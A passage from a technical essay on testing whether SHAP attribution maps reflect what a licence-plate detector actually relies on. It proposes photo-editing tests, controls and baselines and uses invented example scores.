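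The 2023 paper points out that LIME, which like KernelSHAP fits a simple model to a network's outputs, can't distinguish between networks that behave alike but differ inside. LIME's developers presented this as an advantage, and it is one for someone who wants to explain detectors of any design.

### Which output to measure

An intervention inside a detector can improve one box while making the full set worse. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders*, found this in DETR and DINO, two detectors whose candidate boxes exchange information before the final output. For one object in each of 710 images, they ranked the candidates by class score times IoU, then blocked the flow of information from the best candidate to the runner-up in one layer. As a control, they blocked the flow from the best candidate to an unrelated one.

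Compared with the control, the runner-up's quality rose by 0.096 in DETR and 0.037 in DINO. But average quality over all the objects in the image fell by 0.006 in DETR and 0.009 in DINO when each box stayed matched to the same object. When the researchers rematched the boxes to the objects, DETR's drop was no longer distinguishable from zero, while DINO's was still 0.007. Whether the link seemed to help therefore depended on the detector and the output measured.

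The candidates in YOLOv5 don't exchange information in this way, but they compete in non-maximum suppression. If switching off a channel weakened the leading candidate, a neighbor with nearly the same box could take its place, and the final detection would hardly change. Measuring only the leading candidate would then overstate the channel's importance, so it would be better to report the final detection as well.

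### SHAP values for internal features

SHAP can also assign values to features inside a network, and researchers can compare those values with the effects of interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* using a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Because only a few features are active at once, each is more likely than an ordinary unit to have a single meaning.

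They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and 32,768 features from one of its layers. They trained two classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, then calculated SHAP values for the classifiers. Next, they "steered" GPT-2 by raising one feature at a time, and recorded how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table shows the rank correlations between the SHAP values and the steering effects for 116 features.

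| Classifier that SHAP explained | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The correlations for size were statistically significant but weak, since 0.279 corresponds to about 8% of the variation in rank. Neither correlation for direction was significant.

Xie and Al-Moubayed's result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the SHAP values described the classifiers, while the steering changed GPT-2. A feature can help a classifier recognize a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

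Averaging probably caused much of the failure to predict direction. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean activity in 2,000 test reviews and in 100 reference reviews. Both samples come from the same collection, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly due to chance. The classifier's weights alone predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.410. SHAP values for individual reviews also predicted direction better than the averages, but their correlations with the effects were only 0.144 and 0.094 among active features. An attribution map of a single plate photograph avoids the averaging problem.

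The same study found that, for the small neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but all three agreed poorly with the measured effects. So if SHAP and Grad-CAM both highlight the plate, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Mixed channels and unnatural states

Researchers who call a channel "the dog channel" assume that it has one meaning. Dreyer and colleagues treat every channel as a separate concept to get the most detailed explanation, but a channel's concept can be as broad as wavy textures. Geiger and colleagues note that individual units often help to represent several unrelated concepts, so switching off a border channel in a plate detector might also remove information about windows or headlights. Researchers can instead intervene on a combination of channels, or use a sparse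 autoencoder, but they then have to show that the new features are real parts of the computation.

Setting channels to zero can also put the network in a state that no photograph would produce, much as gray patches give it unfamiliar inputs. The frisbee experiment included a partial check, in which zeroing the dog channels had little effect on photographs without dogs. But those channels were probably nearly inactive in such photographs, so zeroing them would have changed little anyway. A more informative test would be to zero other, equally active channels in the photographs with dogs, or to replace the dog channels' activity with that from a similar photograph without a dog.

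Patching uses activity from real inputs, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the copied activity may not fit the activity around it. The book also warns that a network may have redundant circuits for the same task. If two sets of channels both signal a border, replacing one may have no effect even though the detector uses borders. The book recommends combining patching with other interventions, new sets of examples, and controls that patch unrelated activity.

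The type of edit can matter even when the target is the same. Zhang and Zhang also tried redistributing the runner-up's attention between two candidates instead of blocking one link completely. This had different effects, and the researchers couldn't rule out that blocking had simply disrupted the network.

### Who needs claim 4?

Many users of a plate detector, such as the road authority worried about muddy plates, only need to know how its output depends on the photograph. They can test claims 1 to 3 by editing photographs, without deciding what a channel means, and the results are easier to check.

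Looking inside the network is more useful when nobody knows what to edit. A street photograph contains hundreds of things that a detector might rely on, and a ranked list of channels could narrow the search, as it did for the frisbee. The list can still be long. In YOLOv6, with one version of relevance propagation, an average of 18% of a layer's channels accounted for 80% of the relevance. In a layer with 512 channels, an engineer would still have about 93 to inspect.

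Claim 4 also matters for predicting how the detector will handle photographs unlike those in any test. If the engineer knew that the detector combined separate signals for characters and borders, they could predict that a sign with both might cause a false detection. They would still have to photograph such a sign to check the prediction.

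## Which tests would show that the map tracks causal use of the plate?

To judge whether the Warsaw map is correct, we need independent evidence of what the detector relies on. Edited photographs can provide it, and the four tests proposed here would address most of the question. All the detection scores in the worked examples are invented. Tests 1 and 2 measure how the detector responds to plates and their surroundings, without using a map. Tests 3 and 4 check whether SHAP maps match results of that kind.

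### Test 1: Remove the plate or change its context

The analyst starts with a photograph in which the detector finds a plate, then makes three more images. The first replaces the plate with realistic bare bumper. The second shows the same plate, at the same position and size, in a scene where plates don't normally appear, such as against a garden fence. The third shows that scene without the plate.

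Each version gets the Warsaw score, which is confidence times IoU with the target box from the original photograph. A photograph without a plate may produce no final detection, so the analyst should turn off non-maximum suppression and use the candidate box with the highest Warsaw score.

| | Original context | Foreign context | Context adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate present | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
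| Plate absent | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Plate adds | 0.82 | 0.54 | |

The average effect of the plate is (0.82 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.68, and the average effect of the context is (0.37 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.23. The plate adds 0.28 more on the car than on the fence. This difference is the interaction, and it is also how much more the context adds when the plate is present.

Removing the plate from the car lowers the score by 0.82, as claim 1 predicts. The plate on the fence scores 0.55 and the car without its plate only 0.10, as claim 2 predicts. If the detector worked mainly from the car, the car without its plate might still score 0.80 and the plate on the fence only 0.15. A map that highlighted the plate would then mark where people expect the evidence to be.

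Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, separated objects from their usual surroundings by erasing them from everyday photographs with an inpainting program, which fills a gap in an image with plausible content. They compared a classifier's score for an object when that object was missing with its scores when something else was missing. In 24% of cases, the score without the object was higher than the average score for the images that still contained it. Training on edited photographs reduced this to 14%.

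### Comparing the result with SHAP

The two average effects in Test 1 are also Shapley values. Two segments can be added in only two orders. If the plate is added first, it adds 0.54 and the context then adds 0.37. If the context is added first, it adds 0.09 and the plate then adds 0.82. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.68 for the plate and 0.23 for the context. SHAP would return these values if hiding a segment meant replacing it with bare bumper or a fence instead of a flat color. They add up to 0.91, the original photograph's score minus the score of the fence alone.

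To compare them with the usual SHAP values, the analyst needs a gray-fill map that treats the plate as one segment and everything else as another, because dividing the context into pieces can change the plate's value. Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.80 to the plate alone on gray, 0.02 to the car with a gray patch over its plate, and 0 to the fully gray image. The gray-fill values are then 0.85 for the plate and 0.07 for the context. This map ranks the two correctly but understates the context's value by more than two-thirds, perhaps because a white plate on plain gray is unusually easy to detect.

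Because one photograph can't show whether the map tracks causal use of the plate, the analyst can take a few hundred and check whether the plate's gray-fill value is high in the same photographs as its value under realistic replacement. If the map only marks the place where a plate is expected, the two values should have little relation.

The map omits the interaction, as it did for detectors A and C. A detector with scores of 0.92, 0.69, 0.24 and 0.01 would have the same two averages but no interaction.

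The detector may, however, be adding separate evidence from the plate and the car, with the interaction of 0.28 appearing only when its last step converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. If every box is in the right place, the scores are confidences and can be converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). On that scale, the plate adds nearly the same amount on the car (4.6) as on the fence (4.8).

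### Removing a plate convincingly

The most obvious risk is that the inpainting program paints in a new plate. *CrimEdit* (2025), which presents a method for removing, inserting and moving objects in images, warns that ordinary inpainting programs often paint unwanted objects into the gap. On a car with a plate-shaped gap in the usual place, that object could well be another plate. The "plate absent" score would then be high, and the analyst would wrongly attribute it to the rest of the car. Someone therefore has to check every edited photograph for a new plate.

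A realistic fill can still mislead if its effect depends on how many pixels it changes. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed road objects one at a time from 210 street scenes and measured how far each removal shifted a self-driving model's planned path. They used realistic inpainting instead of flat color or blur to keep the images close to what the model normally receives. The object with the largest effect in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for the second-largest. Large vehicles probably do matter more to a driver, but removing them also requires inpainting more of the image.

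Test 1 therefore needs sham edits. In one, the program regenerates a plate-sized piece of bare bumper. In another, the analyst cuts out the plate and pastes it back. Neither should change the score much. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev took the same precaution with their random removals, though they worked on a video detector's numerical features rather than on pixels.

Panda and colleagues also ran their model with three random seeds, and only about 40% of the objects ranked in a scene's top three stayed there. Their model plans by drawing random samples, but YOLOv5 doesn't, so it should return the same boxes each time it processes the same image. An inpainting program may still paint a different bumper each time, so the analyst should average the results over several fills.

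The editing program itself could also be responsible for a result. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares what people and AI models mention when they describe a picture, checked for this by remaking all 1,306 of its edited scenes with a different kind of generator, and the main finding held. A plate study could do the same with little extra work.

Inpainting can't replace the whole context. Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because beyond that the program has to generate most of the scene. Pasting the plate into a real photograph of a fence works better. Pasting can leave seams and mismatched lighting, so the analyst should also paste the plate onto another car. If the score falls as much on the car as on the fence, the pasting probably caused the drop.

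Physically removing the plate is a cleaner test than editing it out digitally. *ObjectDrop* (2024) describes photographing 2,500 scenes before and after an object was taken away, with the camera, lighting and everything else unchanged. License plates suit this method unusually well because most can be unscrewed and then mounted somewhere other than a car, such as on a fence. Photographing even fifty cars this way would show whether the digital edits give similar results.

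### Test 2: Change the parts of the plate

A detector that does well on Test 1 could still be responding to any pale rectangle. Test 2 addresses claim 3, that the detector uses the properties that make the object a plate. The analyst changes four of these properties: the characters, border, color and shape. For example, the analyst could replace the characters with scribbles that have the same amount of ink, and recolor the plate to match the bumper.

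The test needs to change parts of the plate together as well as one at a time, because the detector may be able to use either the characters or the border to find it. Testing every combination of four properties with two settings each takes 16 versions of a photograph. At D-RISE's speed, the detector could process all the versions of 200 photographs in under a minute, so nearly all the work would be editing the photographs.

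Laskowski and Sadkowski suggest a related experiment for future work that puts small adversarial patches on the corners of the plate, like stickers a driver might use to avoid detection. A plain sticker of the same size would be the control. It would also be more informative than the adversarial patch for claim 3, because it hides part of the border without adding a pattern trained to cause errors.

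The analyst should also photograph plate-like objects, such as shop signs and blank stickers, and plates on things that aren't cars. The table gives the expected score for four simple kinds of detector.

| Photograph | Needs characters inside a border | Needs any pale rectangle | Needs any text | Needs the usual place on a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate on a fence | High | High | High | Low |
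| Blank plate on a car | Low | High | Low | High |
| Characters painted on a bare bumper | Low | Low | High | High |
| Bare bumper | Low | Low | Low | High |

A real detector will probably be a mixture. A SHAP map with the whole plate in one segment would highlight the plate for any of the first three kinds, so it can't support claim 3 even if it is accurate. The map would need separate segments for the characters and the border.

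### What plate readers respond to

There is some evidence from real-world use that a plate reader doesn't always need a car. ITV News' *Couple fined for driving in Bath bus lane* (2021) reports that a Surrey couple received a £60 fine for driving in a bus lane in a city they hadn't visited that day. The photograph showed a woman walking in the lane in a T-shirt with the word "KNITTER", which the council's system had matched to the couple's plate, KN19 TER. The council withdrew the fine.

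Xataka On's *License Plate Readers Are Reportedly Collecting Data* summarizes a WIRED investigation that found similar errors in a commercial database. The database contained photographs of political signs outside homes and people in T-shirts with text on them, with no car or plate in view.

The designer Kate Rose has tried to cause such errors on purpose. The Irish Times' *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras* describes clothes covered in license plates that Rose unveiled at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. The summary of a talk by Rose calls the fabrics "ALPR-triggering" (ALPR stands for automatic license-plate reader). According to the product description in Design You Trust's *Anti-Surveillance Fashion Designed To Trigger And Inject Junk Data* (2019), the patterns came from trying out modified plate images on commercial plate-reading services. This account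 comes from the maker rather than from an independent test.

These cases suggest that text can trigger some plate readers without a vehicle. But a plate reader also includes a program that reads characters, and none of the reports separates that program's errors from the detector's. Nobody counts the T-shirts that plate readers ignore. Clothing printed with whole plates has characters, borders and plate-like rectangles, so it wouldn't distinguish between the columns of the table. A photograph of such clothing would still be a good addition to Test 2, with a control version that has the same rectangles but no characters.

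In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization in License Plate Recognition*, Laroca, Cardoso and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment on how well detectors find unfamiliar plates. They trained YOLOv4 to find plates in nine datasets from several parts of the world. The detector found 99.9% of the plates in the test images on average when the training images included some from every dataset but one, and still found 99.5% when they included none from the dataset being tested.

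Only one of the nine datasets had Taiwanese plates, and with that dataset left out of training, the detector still found 99.9% of its plates. For programs that read the characters, the share of plates read fully correctly on the same dataset fell from 90.8% to 62.7%. Laroca and colleagues attribute most reading errors on unseen datasets to differences in fonts and to patterns such as a line under the characters. Finding a plate therefore doesn't seem to require a familiar font or layout.

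That still doesn't establish what the detector does require. In all nine datasets, the plates are on vehicles, so the detector could be recognizing the car. The test also counted only how many plates the detector found, so a detector that drew a box around every pale rectangle would have scored just as well.

In a second study by members of the same group, *A First Look at Dataset Bias in License Plate Recognition*, Laroca, Santos and colleagues (2022) cropped and straightened plates from eight datasets, four Brazilian and four Chinese, and trained a small network to tell which of four datasets a plate came from. The network was right 95.2% of the time for the Brazilian plates and 95.9% for the Chinese ones, compared with 25% for guessing. These results may not show that plate software relies on shortcuts.

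The network was over 97% accurate on two datasets from the same Brazilian state, so it hadn't just learned regional letters. The likely clues were traces of the cameras and of how the image files had been compressed. So a network can learn the source of a plate from details that people would hardly notice. The study conjectures that programs that read plates do this, but it didn't test that. It also didn't test plate detectors, and because the images were cropped, its results don't show whether a detector uses the car.

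In Tests 1 and 2, the analyst should move plates only between photographs from the same camera, because a plate pasted in from another dataset carries traces of the camera that photographed it.

### Test 3: Train a detector that needs a marker

Analysts should also test SHAP on a detector trained to rely on a known cue. About half of the training photographs include a marker, such as an orange disk. The labels mark a plate only if the disk is also in the photograph, so a plate or a disk alone gets no label. The disk's position varies, so it doesn't indicate where the plate is.

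The analyst must then check that training worked by testing the detector on new photographs and realistically removing the plate, the disk or both. The score should be 0.9 when both are present and 0 when either or both are missing. The analyst should also repeat the check with gray fill, because SHAP will use it.

If the detector passes, the formula must give each of the two segments 0.45, because each adds 0.9 when it appears second and nothing when it appears first. For a control detector trained on the same photographs with every plate labeled, the formula should give the plate 0.9 and the disk 0.

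If SHAP maps follow causal use, the disk's value will rise from 0 to 0.45 between the two detectors. A map that only marked the expected place would give the plate more credit than the disk for both detectors. The formula implies equal credit, so a large departure from it would suggest that something else in the procedure was responsible, such as the fill, the segments or too few masks. Passing would support using the Warsaw procedure for claims 1 and 2, but it would not be direct evidence about the Warsaw detector, which learned from different labels.

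The four scores need checking because the map alone can't show whether the detector needs both the plate and the disk. A detector that needed only *one* of the two, and scored 0.9 with either, would also produce a map that gives them 0.45 each.

The segmentation also matters, because equal credit is the right answer only if the plate and the disk are one segment each. Suppose the plate is split into two segments. If the detector needs the disk and either half of the plate, the disk gets 0.6 and each half gets 0.15, as in Shapley's glove market with the disk as the single left glove. If the detector needs the disk and both halves, all three segments get 0.3, so the plate's total is twice the disk's.

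The closest precedent is the biased detector that Yamauchi and colleagues trained with a square marker outside the object's box. Its mAP@0.5 was still 35% without the marker, so it didn't strictly need both the marker and the object. Their training set also seems to have had no images with a marker but no object. Training still favored using the object, because the detector had to distinguish seven classes. A plate detector has only one class, so without training photographs that show a disk but no plate, it could learn to report a plate whenever a disk is present.

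Their results also show why a deletion test can't replace a test with a known answer. For airplanes, D-RISE had a slightly better deletion area than VX-CODE, 0.014 against 0.034, although it tended to highlight only the marker. Removing either cue made the detection collapse, so a map that highlighted only one cue could still score well. On insertion, which requires both cues, VX-CODE did better, scoring 0.891 against 0.680 for D-RISE.

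### Test 4: Compare the map with a painted box

Test 4 measures whether the SHAP map predicts the effects of *new* edits better than the program that paints the inside of the predicted box red. If it doesn't, the map adds no information beyond the detection itself.

The edits should differ from the masks that produced the map, and could include mud-colored patches, glare, and realistic removal of lights or badges. For each edit, the drop in score predicted from SHAP is the sum of the map's values over the changed area, while the drop predicted from the painted box is proportional to how much of the box the edit covers. The analyst then compares both predictions with the actual drop.

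| Edit | Actual drop | SHAP value | Share of box covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud over the plate | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Left light removed | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Bumper repainted | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Wall behind the car replaced | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Road surface replaced | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The correlation between the SHAP values and the actual drops is above 0.99, but this is not strong evidence for the map, because the painted box reaches 0.98 without any information about how the detector works. The plate has such a large effect that any map that singles it out will correlate strongly with the drops.

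The four edits outside the box are therefore the most useful for testing SHAP. Across them, the SHAP values still have a correlation of 0.95 with the drops, while the painted box predicts no change for any of them. A stronger baseline would add a halo that fades with distance from the box, since objects close to a plate are more likely to matter than objects far away. Like the painted box, the halo needs only the detection. If SHAP can't beat this baseline outside the box, the map may still be right that the plate matters (claim 1), but the user could have guessed that from the box.

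Test 4 is worth repeating under other conditions:

- **Random weights.** The analyst makes a map from a copy of the network with random weights and uses it to predict the *trained* detector's responses. If it does as well as the real map, the predictions come from the photograph and not from what the detector learned. Changing the weights did change the maps from VX-CODE. Yamauchi and colleagues found a rank correlation of about zero between its maps before and after randomization, over 100 detections.
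- **Other baselines.** These could include black, blur and a realistic fill. VX-CODE's deletion and insertion results were nearly the same with black and with blur, but that doesn't show that SHAP values for a plate would be.
- **Other segmentations.** The analyst could use more superpixels, fewer, or a plain grid. An advantage that appears with only one of them may be luck.
- **Missed detections.** There is no predicted box to paint, but scoring the nearest candidate box, as the students proposed, would still produce a SHAP map, with a hand-drawn box as the target.

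A map may be most useful when the detector makes a mistake, such as missing a plate. If the map gives a patch of glare a negative value, removing the glare should bring the detection back if the map is right. In an example from Yamauchi and colleagues, a detector labeled a dog as a bird, and VX-CODE highlighted the sky. A painted box would have shown only the dog. Replacing the sky with a wall would test whether the map was right.

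### Guarding against a flattering result

An analyst who tries several baselines, segmentations and scores will probably find one that favors the map. The analyst therefore has to fix the predictions and thresholds before running the detector on any edited photograph. For Test 4, the rule might be that SHAP's average prediction error must be at least 10% lower than that of the halo outside the box, using one named baseline. The analyst could then use the other baselines to check how far the result holds, but not to overturn a failed test.

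Every test should compare versions of the same photograph. Suppose scores vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25, but the drop from a particular edit varies by only 0.10. With 100 photographs, the average drop has a standard error of 0.01. Comparing 100 edited photographs with 100 different untouched ones would give a standard error of about 0.035, which would make small effects hard to detect.

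Checking by eye is necessary but won't catch every trace of editing, since the small network in the dataset-bias study by Laroca and colleagues picked up differences that people find hard to see. A better check is to train a classifier to tell regenerated patches of bumper from untouched ones. If it beats guessing on new photographs, traces remain, and the analyst has to rely on the sham edits to show that the plate detector doesn't react to those traces.

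An analyst who compares groups of photographs, such as day and night, needs to compare plates with similar starting detection scores. The starting score affects the deletion area, and maps may also be less faithful where the detector is weak, as Biswas found with deepfakes. If a map fails on night photographs, the cause might therefore be the detector's weakness at night.

The margin of error should describe variation between photographs, not between masks. Running more masks on the same three photographs makes those maps more precise but doesn't show how the result would vary on other photographs. A simple way to estimate this variation is to draw many new samples from the set of photographs, allowing repeats, and measure how much the result changes. Photographs of the same car should stay together in this resampling because they are not independent tests.

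### What would establish each claim

Claim 1 requires the least evidence. Realistically removing the plate would have to lower the detector's score clearly more than regenerating an equal area of bumper does, in most photographs and with more than one inpainting program.

Claim 2 requires the plate to score higher in a foreign context than the original context scores without a plate. The result should hold for several foreign contexts, because a detector might find a plate on a plain fence but miss it among shop signs. Another car wouldn't count as a foreign context, since it also has a bumper and lights.

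Claim 3 holds only if the detector's score drops when the analyst removes the characters or border but leaves a pale rectangle of the same size. Blank rectangles and ordinary signs should also score low. If removing the border lowered the score but removing the characters did not, the analyst would have to narrow the claim to the border.

All of this would be true of the detector even without a map. For the map to count as evidence, its values would have to agree with the realistic values in Test 1, give the disk and the plate their correct shares in Test 3, and do better than the painted box and its halo in Test 4. A map that met these conditions could support claims 1 and 2 for similar new photographs without a full set of edits each time. It could support claim 3 only if its segments separated the parts of the plate and its values for those parts matched the results of Test 2.

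Establishing claim 4 would require interventions inside the network, because no set of edited photographs could do it. The four scores in Test 1 fit a detector that adds up separate evidence from the plate and the car just as well as one with an internal signal that becomes strong only for a plate on a car.
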